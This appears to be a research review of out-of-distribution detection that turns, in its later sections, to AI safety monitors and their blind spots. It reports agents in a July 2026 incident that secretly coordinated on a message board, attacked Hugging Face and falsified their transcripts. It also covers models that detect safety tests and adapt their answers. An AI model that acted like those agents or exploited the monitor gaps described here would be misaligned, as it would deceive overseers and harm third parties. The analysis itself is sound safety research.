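A set of supposedly unknown images often includes some that show known classes. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the test counts it as a miss. Suppose a detector misses 12% of true unknowns, and 10% of the test images show known classes. It should accept about 95% of the known-class images, so its measured miss rate is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 95% = 20.3%, and nearly half of that comes from correct decisions.

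OpenOOD leaves out some overlapping images, including 1,305 from the far unknowns in its CIFAR tests. Every image in NINCO and another set, ImageNet-OOD, was inspected. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares these sets with older ones and with a new set of its own. It uses a strong classifier, EVA02-L, and reports the best of 21 detectors for each set. The results are therefore somewhat better than a user should expect, because a user has to choose a detector in advance.

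| Test set | Inspected for known classes? | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | No | 1.2% |
| Textures | No | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | No | 48.2% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older sets | Yes | 12.2% |
| NINCO | Yes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Yes | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Yes | 65.0% |

The 11 older sets, including the first three in the table, average 22.6% without cleaning, compared with 12.2% for the cleaned samples. The comparison is rough because the cleaned collection uses only part of each set.

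Fi-ImageNet-1k uses the opposite mistake, unknown objects that ImageNet's creators labelled as known classes. Another team had re-examined all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked these again using reverse image search, descriptions written by a language model, and pictures of the most similar known classes. Of these images, 655 showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, 962 did show a known class, and 980 were too ambiguous to settle. Careful human labels were unreliable too, since 197 of the 474 images that the earlier team had explicitly marked as belonging to no ImageNet class showed an object from one.

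These 655 images are hard because people had mistaken every one for a known class. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The 65% miss rate is therefore closer to a worst case than to the rate for randomly chosen unknowns.

Detection on the same images improves greatly when the names of the unknowns are available. Some detectors compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flag the image if the other names match well enough. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this method with SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. When a language model filled the list with 20 close relatives of each known class, the detector missed about 51% of the unknowns, the best result on this test. When the list contained the true names of the 522 kinds of unknown object, it missed 6%. SigLIP2 could therefore tell most of these objects apart from the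 known classes, but only when their names were on the list.

### Results that do not carry over

Some researchers fit a detector using a sample of unknowns, then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that such a detector may mostly learn to recognise the collection. They fitted a linear detector to a classifier's features twice, once with unknowns from the test collection and once with unknowns from other collections only. They compared both with a distance-based score that needs no unknowns. The table gives the AUROC for each.

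| Unknowns used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| From the test collection | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| From other collections only | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, a detector fitted to the wrong unknowns performed worse than one that wasn't fitted at all. The common practice of choosing a single setting on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results.

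The best detector also depends on the kind of image. Krumpl and colleagues tested everyday photographs, medical images and pictures from industrial inspection, and found these average AUROCs:

| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance at several layers, weighted using sample unknowns | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
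| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

PRISM combines features from early and late layers of the network before measuring how unusual they are, because late layers can discard details that would reveal an unknown input. It had the best overall average with the same settings throughout, but its developers chose the test data, and it may be less effective on other data.

Results can be much worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, covers 264 test settings. Among detectors that learned without examples of unknowns, the best averaged an AUROC of 53.1%, and all had medians within one percentage point of chance.

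Results on text vary widely. Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on held-out news subjects went well, but Li and colleagues got poor results with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four scores computed from its logits failed to flag 83–88% of sentence pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. They also failed to flag 95–96% of pairs based on image captions, about the same share as for familiar pairs. The caption result is less worrying because those pairs have the same three possible labels, and BART may still classify them correctly.

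### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

In 2021 Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe how people came to assume that training a more accurate classifier would automatically improve detection. They point out that Vaze's team and others had compared networks with different designs and sizes, so training methods were not the only possible cause of this pattern.

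To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared 56 versions of one design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each version, with eight sets of unknowns. Detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38) up to the level of the standard version, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, but the correlation (−0.08) was so weak that extra accuracy probably made little difference on average.

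The decline was large for some methods that modify the network's activations, and absent for a method that compares whole sets of softmax probabilities. Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These techniques raise accuracy but narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores of known and unknown images overlap more.

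Better networks can still help. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector for ResNet-50 missed 80% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, while the best for EVA02-L missed 65%. EVA02-L was also the more accurate classifier, but it is about twelve times larger and was trained on more data, so its accuracy may not explain the lower miss rate.

Extra training data can also make a test too easy. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection improved almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%, then varied more. Some of the best models did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, but they had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection its images come from, so the "unknown" classes were not new to them.

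### What uncertainty and distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate whether an input came from the training distribution, but that most detectors measure something else. Methods that use softmax probabilities or logits measure whether the network is unsure which known label to give. Distance methods measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. A known input and an unknown one can give the same result on either measure.

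Known inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which can make a network's choice of label uncertain. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores could barely separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 60%.

Unknown inputs can also get confident labels. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, and was as confident about them as about real trucks. Large networks also gave confident labels to images of stripes. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unknowns, detectors based on the top softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of unknowns. That is much worse than most of Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, which came from one strong classifier with a detector picked for each collection.

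Distance-based detectors fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish a new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

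To estimate how much of this error a better distance method could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier did not separate them completely. With the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but they tested only a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate the images better.

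Much of the remaining error arose because the useful features were mixed with many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to select the most informative combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But a selection that improved detection on one collection of unknowns worsened it on others. This is consistent with Lee and Kang's results, where a detector did very well on the collection it was fitted to but much less well on a new one.

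### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger networks learn more varied features, so they are more likely to have learned the one that distinguishes an unknown from the known classes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved slowly with network size when the unknowns resembled known classes. A larger network also gives the detector no indication of which features will matter for the next unknown.

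Outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on example outliers, has a different drawback. When Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on known classes in new conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Training a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images may also lower its confidence on familiar objects that look unusual.

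Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble the unknowns that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but could not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

Ensembles and related methods rely on disagreement between models, which shrinks as the training set grows because fewer models fit the data. It also shrinks on inputs from unknown classes, which don't become rarer when a developer collects more pictures of known ones. In an experiment with one such method, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

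These experiments show that uncertainty and distance scores cannot guarantee detection but can still be useful. For example, the CLIP detector caught almost all handwritten digits because they look so different from photographs.

### Density models

A density model estimates how probable an input is among the known data, which sounds closer to the right question. But the chance that an input $x$ is unknown depends on how common unknowns are and on the ratio

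$\dfrac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$

and a density model supplies only the bottom half.

Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show that a worse model of the known data can be a better detector. In their example, known values are centred on 0 and unknown values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known values gives the highest probability to values near 0. Its AUROC is only about 86%, partly because it gives a known value of −2 the same low probability as an unknown value of 2. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, has an AUROC of about 92% because it always gives the lower of two values the higher probability.

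Something similar happens with real images. Li and colleagues modelled ImageNet features with one bell-shaped cloud per class, then made the model less accurate by replacing the clouds' measured shape with a sphere. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved steadily as the model became less accurate.

Density models can also learn the wrong level of detail. The models trained by Nalisnick and colleagues gave images of house numbers a higher probability than photographs like those they were trained on. One explanation is that such models rely mostly on relationships between neighbouring pixels, which can be simple even in an image of something new. Li and colleagues found a related failure in a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model had trained only on ImageNet, but it often restored noisy images from Textures accurately, so its restoration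 error was useless for flagging them. It detected images from iNaturalist reasonably well.

Learning more detail about the known classes doesn't always make a model better at detecting unknown ones. Suppose half of the known images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within each half. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will give any particular dog a probability 100 times lower than any particular cat. That difference is correct, but it doesn't help to detect birds.

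Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test flags inputs whose probability is unusually high as well as those whose probability is unusually low, but it doesn't specify which property should be typical. If a model draws 1,000 numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their squares add up to about 1,000 and their average is close to 0. A list of 1,000 zeros has a typical average but a very unusual sum of squares.

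BayesANT, the DNA classifier, supplies the numerator of the ratio because it can describe a new species as a generic member of its genus. It is much harder to describe every image that a classifier might receive.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect unknowns from known data alone. For a rule $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be its error rate on known inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of unknowns it accepts. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs is unknown, the total error is

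$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$

Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule once it has enough known data. It must do this for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. They focus on cases where $\alpha$ could be anything, since the training data contain no information about it. They prove that learning is then impossible unless

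$\min_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$

where "min" means the lowest error that the available rules can reach or approach. A single rule must do as well on the mixture as two separate rules could do, one chosen for the known inputs and one for the unknowns.

This condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose known inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unknown inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where no rule can tell them apart, so if half of all inputs are unknown, the total error is at least 25%.

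The overlap also stops an algorithm from finding the best rule. That rule accepts everything below 1 and rejects everything above 2, but whether it accepts or rejects what falls between 1 and 2 depends on how common unknowns are.

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Total error if the rule accepts 1 to 2 | Total error if it rejects 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

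The training data contain only known inputs, so they look the same in both rows, and the algorithm cannot tell which row applies however much training data it has. Even if it accepts some of the middle and rejects the rest, its error in one of the rows will be at least 20 percentage points above the best possible. Such overlap occurs in practice when different species have identical DNA barcodes.

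Fang and colleagues show that if known and unknown inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unknown, except in trivial cases where all the available rules separate known from unknown in the same way. They prove similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$.

In ordinary classification, an algorithm can learn if its rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for detecting unknowns if the rules can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many. This holds even when no input could be both known and unknown, because a finite sample leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap could be either.

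For ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because they have a limited number of pixels and colours, but there are so many possible images that this offers no practical reassurance.

The theorems rule out a single detector that works for every kind of unknown, but a particular detector may still work on a particular kind. Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can succeed under narrower conditions, and they recommend designing different detectors for different situations.

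### A weaker standard and more positive results

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that detection is learnable in more cases if the definition of success is relaxed. The usual *uniform* standard requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every distribution under consideration. Their *non-uniform* standard lets that number depend on the distribution, as long as the algorithm eventually stops and its rule is then accurate enough.

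The difference is clearest when every unknown is farther than some distance $\tau$ from all known data, and the developer knows $\tau$. The algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the training set grows. A DNA program that accepts the nearest match only above a similarity cutoff uses the same idea.

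The number of training examples the algorithm needs depends on how scattered the known data are. Suppose the data form 10 small, widely separated clusters of equal size. The algorithm wrongly rejects a known input if it has no training example from that input's cluster, and it needs about 44 examples to bring the expected share of known inputs rejected down to 1%. With 1,000 clusters, it needs about 4,600. For any particular distribution, some number of examples is enough, but no single number is enough for every distribution, so detection is not uniformly learnable. It becomes uniformly learnable if the known data must fit within a region of limited size, because that limits the number of widely separated clusters.

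Garov and Chaudhuri work out which other assumptions are sufficient. In every row of the table, known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform standard | Uniform standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known minimum size | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has limited size |
| The known or the unknown data have a density that cannot change too abruptly | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has limited size |
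| The known region has no holes or dents | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No holes or dents, and the known data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even if the region has limited size |

The negative result in the first row is stronger than the one Fang and colleagues proved, because it holds under the weaker standard and for any set of rules. It also disproves their conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some available rule makes no errors. In the counterexample, each rule rejects a single number from 0 to 1 and accepts all the others. The VC dimension is 1, but it is impossible to tell from a finite list of accepted numbers which number the rule rejects.

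Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data, or at least the benchmarks, have properties that make detection easier, such as a gap between known and unknown examples. Their results do not show that any particular application has this gap, and a developer cannot measure the distance to unknowns that nobody has seen. Even with a gap, the number of examples a detector needs can grow extremely fast with the number of dimensions, and images have thousands of dimensions.

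The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs are different images, so they need not overlap as pixels. But the features of cats and dogs did overlap in the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, and a distance rule based on those features can't use a gap between the original pictures.

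## Where does a new kind of misbehaviour end up in an AI safety monitor?

A safety monitor can return only the answers its developer defined. If none of them describes a new kind of misbehaviour, the monitor may pass it as safe or flag it under a category meant for something else. The outcome depends on the type of monitor and on what is new about the misbehaviour.

### What monitors read and what they return

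Monitoring prevents harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or a human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government.

Some guard models choose from a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard reads a user's message or an assistant's reply and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it adds the codes of one or more categories from its list. Version 3 has 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, elections and abuse of code interpreters. It has no "other" category, and none for an assistant that lies about what a software tool did.

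Other guard models take their list of categories from a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, classifies text using a policy that the user supplies. Users can add a category by editing the policy instead of retraining the model, but someone has to think of it first.

A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and turns them into a score for one property, such as harmful intent. A linear probe with activations $h$, learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$ gives the score

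$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe learned weights of 3 and 0, with $b = -3$. A harmful training example with activations of 2 and 0 scores 0.95, and a safe one with 0 and 0 scores 0.05. A new harm with activations of 0 and 5 also scores 0.05, because the probe gives the second activation a weight of 0. Real probes have thousands of weights and few are exactly zero, but many different sets of activations still produce the same score. The ignored activation is like the DNA letter that all the known species in a genus share.

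The last type of monitor is a general language model that checks another model's work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common for AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down before acting, or both. Its output varies. As OpenAI explains in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, a second model in its coding product Codex can review commands that need elevated permissions before they run. This reviewer needs no list of harms, and it can either block a command or ask the user to confirm it.

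OpenAI also has a monitor that reads the complete record of an agent's session, including the agent's reasoning. It judges whether the agent did what the user intended and followed the company's security rules. These criteria cover more than any list of misbehaviours could, because an agent can depart from the user's intention in a way nobody has written down. But the monitor then assigns the session a category and a severity level, so a new behaviour still ends up in some category.

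### Three ways of being new

A familiar harm can appear in an unfamiliar setting, such as a request for dangerous instructions in a format the guard model has never seen. As with the infrared photograph of a known animal, the right label already exists. A wrong answer is therefore misclassification rather than misfiling, and more varied training examples may fix it.

An unfamiliar harm can also appear in a familiar setting. Feng and colleagues built one of their test sets from ordinary prompts followed by replies in which the assistant seems to want to control the user. They based it on a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. The prompts contain no warning signs, and a monitor trained on requests for weapons or hate speech has no examples of this kind of harm.

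Finally, a model can produce familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. For example, it may refuse a dangerous request because it refuses all such requests, or only because it suspects a test. If the two refusals are worded identically, a monitor that reads only the reply cannot tell them apart, just as a barcode method cannot separate two species with identical barcodes. A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning might be able to, if the model writes its reason down.

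Unfamiliar prompts and a new kind of harm can occur together. Feng and colleagues sort their test sets by whether the prompts are unlike the training data or only the replies are. Their conversations in which an assistant secretly uses software tools have unfamiliar prompts, and the harm is also new.

### Passed as safe, or flagged under the wrong heading

A monitor may mislabel a new kind of harm as "safe", which normally leads to no action, as when a newly arrived pest is reported as a harmless native insect.

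If the monitor flags the new harm under the wrong heading, the response may not fit the problem. For example, a team that receives a report of a software fault will repair the fault and restart the system, which doesn't help much if the real problem was what the agents were trying to do. When every flag blocks the action, whatever its heading, a wrong heading does little immediate harm, but it can still mislead people who later count incidents or decide what to fix.

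Feng and colleagues trained guard models on data that excluded several kinds of misbehaviour. On average, the models flagged only 39% of conversations containing those kinds and passed the rest as safe. The test's only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", so any flag counts as a success, whatever the reason for it.

Measuring how often new harms get the wrong heading would take more work. A tester would have to decide in advance which response each new harm requires, then check whether the monitor's answer triggers it. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 100 conversations showing a new harm, but sends 25 of those 40 to the wrong team. Its recall is 40%, but only 15% of the conversations get the right response. BayesANT showed this kind of gap for DNA, between recognising a new species and placing it correctly. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for a safety monitor.

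### How far a written description reaches

The July 2026 incident produced some evidence on monitors that search for a behaviour described in words. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their method.

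The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Because this was too much to read in full, they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the whole set for one described behaviour at a time. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them, added a subcategory if one applied, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The team started with eight searches, including ones for deceiving humans, evading security checks and attacking Hugging Face, and later added four more.

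The investigators added a search for tampering after their search for deception failed to pick up agents that falsified entries in their own transcripts. They had found examples while following up the deception search's results. The new search led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but it missed cases they already knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. A search for agents deleting or editing messages also turned up a communication channel that the search for unofficial channels had missed.

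The wording of a description also changed the counts. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and thinks the model applied that description narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

This was an investigation, not a controlled test. Nobody knows how many examples of each behaviour the transcripts contain, so recall can't be calculated. METR thinks most of the missed tampering went undetected because it was complicated, with much of it happening in background processes, so a better description might not have caught it.

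GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The write-up did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second review suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change. The search had found the right passage, but a person relying on the summary could have dismissed it.

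The investigators sorted the message board differently, using fixed text patterns to assign each entry to one of six types, such as a question, a result or a piece of a file. About 7% of the 1.2 million entries matched none of the patterns and were left uncategorised. METR suspects that most of these were pieces of files that the patterns did not match. An "uncategorised" group can therefore consist mainly of known things, and anyone looking for new behaviour there would have to remove them first.

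A broad category can also hide a change. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents from one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, so a monitor that reported only the total would not have shown the sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

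AISI has used a monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. This is sensible because the estimate covers the kinds of cheating people had already noticed, and the monitor may miss a larger share of other kinds.

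OpenAI has evidence that its existing safeguards would have reacted to the July incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer from Codex flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording it was tested on. OpenAI also reports that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous hacking by customers would have flagged the agents' output. Neither result is much evidence about new kinds of harm, because stealing credentials and breaking into servers are familiar ones, and OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what had happened. The test tasks also asked for working attacks on software, so the hacking classifiers would probably also have flagged an agent that followed its instructions.

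### How OpenAI noticed the message board

OpenAI had switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do, so none of them failed in July. The alerts came from ordinary security tools and from an outage. METR's remit did not include how effective the safeguards were, so most of this account comes from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
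| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Traced the scan to a hacking evaluation that was using a software store as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the store unavailable | Found that somebody had gained administrator access, took the store offline and closed the weakness; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
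| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Stopped the evaluation, then found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

On 27 June the responders correctly described the activity, including the message board. The problem came when they had to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue.

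The response in early July looks more like a misclassification. OpenAI treated the event as a compromise of its software store. It revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the store's developer about the flaw, which are suitable responses to an intrusion. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at the time of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. The replacement store contained none of the old messages, but by the evening of 8 July, about a day after the new runs began, agents had set up another board. METR traces the attack on Hugging Face to the projects they organised there.

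A better heading might not have prevented the attack. Even if staff had filed the early alerts under "agents cooperating without permission", they might still have restarted the tests after closing the weakness. But OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

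The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale at AISI. A model taking a misconfigured, unsolvable hacking test ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Such alerts respond to network events, so they can go off even if nobody has foreseen the behaviour behind them. They describe those events in network terms, however, so someone then has to work out that an AI agent's behaviour was the cause.

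OpenAI's new procedure depends less on that judgement. According to CyberScoop, the company will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. A pause is a reasonable first response to many kinds of problem, even one filed under the wrong heading.

### When models suspect a test

Most evidence about monitors comes from tests, but OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may adapt its answers to what the testers seem to want. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) separately reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models AISI tested before release.

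This could make misbehaviour look much rarer than it is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of the testers' tasks, the testers will see it misbehave about 1% of the time. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 4.1% of them, about four times as often. Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. The agents in July knew they were being evaluated and attacked Hugging Face anyway, mostly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked.

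A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect the monitor's results. One of Feng and colleagues' test sets contains conversations in which the assistant mentions in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation, then changes its behaviour and plans for harmful outcomes. A monitor could learn to treat such remarks as a warning sign. But if a model makes them in nearly every test, they don't help the monitor tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. And if the model makes them less often in real use, a monitor that relies on them may miss harmful conversations it would have caught in a test.

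## Does asking "have I seen this before?" catch unseen kinds of misbehaviour?

An OOD detector measures how much a conversation differs from past data, not how harmful it is. It therefore works as a safety monitor only if new kinds of misbehaviour look unusual and most harmless conversations don't. Two studies from 2026 tested this. A detector called T3, which learned only from safe text, had very low error rates, but its safe and harmful examples mostly came from different sources. On the MOOD benchmark, which kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data, adding OOD detectors to a guard model raised the share of unseen misbehaviour it caught from 31% to 39%.

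### A detector trained only on safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) trained T3 on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into a list of numbers that gives its position, with texts of similar meaning close together. T3 then compares a new prompt's position with those of the safe examples.

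The comparison gives each text a neighbourhood that extends to the $k$-th nearest other text in its own group, either the safe examples or the new prompts. In the invented example below, each text is a point on a line and $k$ is 1. The safe examples are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new prompts are at 2.4, 2.9, 10 and 10.5.

| Measure | What it records | Prompt at 2.4 | Prompt at 10 | Prompt at 10 if 10.5 never arrives |
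| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Whether the prompt lies in any safe example's neighbourhood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | The number of such neighbourhoods, divided by $k$ times the number of safe examples | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | The share of safe examples inside the prompt's own neighbourhood | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Whether there is at least one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

("Recall" here does not mean the share of harmful items that a monitor flags.) The prompt at 10 scores zero on all four measures because it is far from every safe example. But if the prompt at 10.5 is missing, the nearest new prompt is the one at 2.9. The neighbourhood around 10 then grows to include two safe examples, and the coverage of the prompt at 10 looks normal. So a prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts T3 receives with it.

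T3 takes four measures from each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers for each prompt. It learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe text and flags prompts with other combinations. One version describes the normal combinations with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and another uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around them.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR95 of 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for the best baseline. The 75.2% is for a guard model called DuoGuard, but other baselines in their results did better. The table gives the lower FPR95 of T3's two versions and the lowest for any other method they tested.

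| Harmful text | T3 | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard) |
| HarmBench (adversarial attacks) | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
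| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but they seem to have reported the share of harmful prompts missed when it accepts 95% of safe ones. On one benchmark with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe test prompts, T3's two versions score 22.17% and 25.17%. Those scores equal 133 and 151 of the 600 harmful prompts, but they don't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The 2.0% is therefore probably the share of harmful posts that T3 misses. That is still a very good result, but at this setting T3 would flag 5% of harmless prompts, not 2%.

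T3's accuracy also depends on its encoder and on which measures it uses. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the OffensEval test with an 8-billion-parameter encoder, T3's FPR95 rose to between 28% and 40%. When they used only two of the four measures, precision and density gave an FPR95 of 21–35% on four test sets, while recall and coverage gave 0.1–3.9%. Most of T3's accuracy thus comes from recall and coverage, which depend on the other new prompts, so T3 might be less accurate when a single harmful prompt arrives among ordinary ones.

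### Harmful text or just different text?

The harmful examples in OffensEval are social media posts, while the safe examples are mostly instructions to an AI assistant. A detector that only distinguished posts from instructions would do very well on this test but would also flag harmless posts. Lee and Kang found a similar problem in image tests, where some detectors mostly learned to recognise which collection an image came from. Running harmless social media posts through T3 would show how much this matters, but Ganguly and colleagues report no such test.

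Their tests on specialised subjects leave the same doubt. T3 had an FPR95 below 1% on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, but the tests included no matching set of harmless prompts. In another experiment, they used mathematics problems as the safe text, and nearly every method separated these problems from questions about philosophy, literature or cooking, often almost perfectly. Those questions are harmless, so a detector can recognise a change of subject very accurately without detecting any danger.

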